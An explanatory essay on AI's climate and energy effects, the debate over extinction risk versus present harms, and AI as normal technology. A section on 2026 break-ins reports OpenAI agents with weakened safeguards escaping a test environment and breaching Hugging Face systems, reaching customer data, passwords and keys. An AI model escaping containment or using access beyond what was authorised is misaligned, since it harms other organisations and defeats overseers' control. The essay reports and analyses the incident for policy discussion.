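AI already heats the planet slightly, because the electricity that data centres use turns into heat. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The table compares this with larger flows of heat and energy.

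| Flow | Average power (TW) | Compared with data centres in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 0.055 | 1 |
| Data centres, 2030 (IEA projection) | 0.11 | 2 times |
| World energy use | 20 | 360 times |
| Heat trapped by the greenhouse gases people have added | 1,400 | 25,000 times |
| Extra heat needed for a runaway greenhouse (low estimate) | 21,000 | 390,000 times |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 120,000 | 2.2 million times |

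By the simple energy-balance formula, the heat from all data centres warms the Earth by about 0.00003 °C.

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, and those built for AI used 50% more. The IEA expects the total to roughly double to 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would reach the runaway limit in about 95 years. If it grew by 50% a year, it would get there in about 32 years, but within ten years data centres would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates. They could keep growing that fast only if power stations and chip factories multiplied far faster than they do today, as they would in an industrial explosion.

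Data centres contribute more to global warming through the fuel that powers them than through the heat they give off. The IEA expects their emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035, or about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. By a rough calculation, the carbon dioxide from one year of current operation traps about as much heat as the machines gave off that year, and unlike waste heat, it keeps warming the planet for centuries. Switching to clean electricity would therefore do far more for the climate than cooling the computers differently.

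### Claims that the heat already matters

Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that the Earth has little capacity left for extra heat and that growth in computing could cause a sudden ecological collapse. They are right that fossil fuels and nuclear power add heat to the planet, and that ecosystems can change abruptly. But their argument depends on a limit they never quantify. According to climate physics, the runaway limit is hundreds of thousands of times higher than the heat from data centres. A dangerous tipping point could come much earlier, but greenhouse gases would almost certainly trigger it first.

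Zhu and Zhu want humanity to hold its total heat output at about today's level, with AI offsetting its own heat by reducing waste elsewhere, for example by planning more efficient routes for the 40,000 or more large ships at sea. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies and governments removed the barriers to adopting them. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times what the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that some of the savings might disappear, since people often use more of something when it becomes cheaper. Their cap is much stricter than it needs to be, because ten times today's waste heat would warm the planet by only about 0.1 °C.

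TechRadar's *'Like many small fires'* claims that heat from data centres "may dramatically alter global climate". It reports on a preprint, *The data heat island effect*, in which Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) used NASA satellite data to measure ground temperatures around thousands of data centres outside dense cities. They compared the temperature when each centre opened with the average for the previous five years. The ground was 2.07 °C warmer on average, and still 1 °C warmer 4.5 kilometres away. They estimate that this warming could affect more than 340 million people.

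Waste heat could not cause so much warming over such a large area. Ground that is 1 °C warmer radiates about 5 watts more per square metre, so keeping the ground that warm for 4.5 kilometres around a data centre would take more than 300 megawatts. Wind would carry away still more heat. The researchers' database lists about 11,000 data centres. If these shared the world's 55 gigawatts of data-centre power equally, each would give off only 5 megawatts.

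The Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, notes that the preprint only implicitly attributes the warming to waste heat. The warming could also occur because builders replace plants with roofs and car parks, which get hotter in the sun. Neither explanation easily accounts for a sudden jump in temperature when a centre opens, since builders clear the land earlier and operators add servers gradually. Even if all the measured warming were real, it would affect about half a percent of the Earth's surface and raise the global average temperature by less than 0.01 °C.

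There is better evidence for a smaller local effect. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes a Phoenix study that measured air temperatures upwind and downwind of data centres. At four sites, exhaust from cooling equipment warmed neighbourhoods about 500 metres away by 0.7 to 2.2 °C, according to the trade publication Facilities Dive. Summer heat already kills people in Phoenix, so this warming matters, but planners can reduce the harm by keeping data centres away from homes.

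### Electricity, water and land

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, but they can strain local supplies. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a share of 22% for Ireland. The IEA finds that a large new customer can raise electricity prices where supply is tight but can lower them where there is spare capacity, because more customers then share the fixed costs. Some American developers plan to burn gas on site because connecting to the grid takes too long.

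Water use depends on how operators cool the machines. *Imperial College additional evidence* reports that air conditioning can avoid heavy water use but raise a centre's energy consumption by as much as a third. Power stations also need land. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes a planned 500-megawatt solar farm that will cover about 14 square kilometres of public desert in Nevada.

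The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But making a video or running an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text query. Total use is therefore rising despite these efficiency gains.

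### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, objected that the letter emphasised imagined future dangers and ignored harms already happening. They pointed to companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic content and disclose how they build their systems.

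Others made similar complaints. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called fearmongering about existential risks "not constructive". A paper on global AI governance, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argues that wealthy countries' fear of extinction diverts concern from people in poorer countries who are already suffering. It also reports that a British House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated but did not rule out catastrophe.

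This objection holds only if talk of extinction causes people or institutions to do less about present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions several of the ways this might happen. Critics say that warnings of extinction increase hype and investment, but ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the warnings. Critics also say the warnings give technology executives more influence. The paper accepts that executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of extinction is why they are prominent.

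In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned each participant to read five headlines and short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the same style so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

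The table shows how existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings compared with reading nothing. The last column takes account of the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
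| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the drop of 0.42 in the second study supports the distraction argument, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The published figures make a drop of more than about 0.2 points in the third study unlikely. In every group in that study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Reading about extinction seems to make people worry more about extinction without making them worry much less about anything else.

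The experiments measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, so they could not show the effect of years of news coverage or whether governments and charities move money from one problem to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Institutions have fixed budgets, so they could neglect present harms even if the public cared about both present and future ones.

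Talk of extinction may also fail to win much public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They conclude from tests of different messages that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners worried about extinction might therefore gain more support by talking about present harms too.

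### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species. They expect it to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades. Narayanan's July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* distinguishes four stages: better AI models, useful products, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around them. Reorganisation is the slowest. Factories took about 40 years to make full use of electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs that had developed around steam engines.

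This history is a reason to doubt a sudden industrial explosion, but not a decisive one, because an automated economy could build new factories without retraining the workers in old ones. It would still need workable designs, materials and permission to build.

Narayanan accepts that the framework might fail if AI began to improve itself recursively. When Anthropic reported in September that its AI was leading more of its research, Narayanan replied that delegating tasks to AI is far from automating the whole process. He noted that software companies where AI writes nearly all the code still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work that nobody can specify clearly enough to hand over. METR later found that AI had substantially accelerated Anthropic's progress, which is evidence that delegation can have a large effect, but people still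 made the most important contributions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people already perform close to the limit on many tasks, because some events are inherently unpredictable. In a passage quoted on Noahpinion, they predict that AI will not forecast elections much better than trained humans. Smith thinks intelligence may have such limits but points out that AI systems can be copied. A million systems no wiser than the best humans could still do an enormous amount of work.

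### The break-ins of 2026

Some researchers see present failures as early evidence of the loss of control that could lead to a planetary catastrophe. Their main example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says its models exploited flaws in shared systems and escaped a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and it attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

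According to Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took over five days. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal passwords and keys, a database and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any software it sent to users, though this does not prove that they were unable to.

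80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that such incidents make a once theoretical danger concrete. It accepts that they have not caused significant damage, but says loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the cybersecurity company Recorded Future blames human decisions instead. Both explanations can be right. People chose to run powerful systems with weak safeguards, and the systems then did things their developers had not authorised. A more serious loss of control could also begin with careless human decisions.

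The attack was digital. It shows that AI agents can escape a restricted system and work towards a goal by breaking into another company's computers. It does not show that they wanted lasting power, could survive attempts to shut them down, or could build anything in the physical world, let alone the industry needed to overheat the planet.

Smaller physical harms would require much less than a planetary catastrophe. An agent that broke into a power company could cut off electricity to homes and hospitals without using robots. The IEA warns that AI makes cyberattacks easier and that energy companies are becoming more vulnerable as they rely more on digital systems. The Hugging Face attack is therefore stronger evidence of danger to computer-controlled infrastructure than of danger to the oceans or atmosphere.

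### Policies for both concerns

Some measures would help with both present harms and a possible loss of control. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that people on both sides of the debate support transparency, independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They find that the American federal government has taken little concrete action so far. They also recommend better cyberdefence for hospitals, schools and power grids, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These would make attacks harder, whether by a person or an AI system.

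Public reporting of incidents would also serve both concerns, since customers need to know about breaches and researchers need evidence of what AI systems do. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says European law has important gaps that could let similar cases go unreported. It cites two more incidents that came to light later, one involving the software service RubyGems in May and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Better reporting of energy use could also help. The IEA wants these figures so it can forecast electricity demand, and they could also show whether computing was starting to grow towards a dangerous scale.

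Present harms from AI can also weaken a society's ability to deal with later dangers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that these harms can make other existential risks worse. For example, if synthetic media left people unable to agree on basic facts, governments would find it harder to agree on limits to industrial heat. The paper suggests possible mechanisms but does not estimate how much they matter.

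The concerns conflict more directly over restrictions on AI itself. The journalist Derek Thompson admires *AI as Normal Technology* but asks what happens if it is wrong. He thinks the dangers may justify preventing companies from releasing some systems. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that publicly available models are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions would have to become steadily harsher to work. They prefer to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), warns that drastic controls would worsen problems such as inequality if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

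Resilience works best for damage that leaves institutions able to respond. A hospital can restore its computers after an attack, but nobody could remove mirror bacteria that had spread through the soil, and people might never regain control from a superintelligence. Preventing such outcomes may justify restrictions that would be excessive for ordinary cybercrime. Narayanan himself suggests regulating the point at which AI research becomes a closed loop without meaningful human oversight. Such a rule would leave most current uses of AI alone, but regulators would need access to companies' internal research to enforce it.

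Money and political attention are limited, and preventing some of the planetary scenarios would take more of them than preventing others. Not creating mirror bacteria would cost little. Heat from industry would not become dangerous until industry had grown hundreds of times larger, so for now governments mainly need to watch how fast it is growing. Research on controlling advanced AI is more expensive and needs some of the same specialists who could study bias or fraud. Local limits on data centres could both protect residents and slow AI development, but companies might build elsewhere, perhaps where electricity comes from coal.
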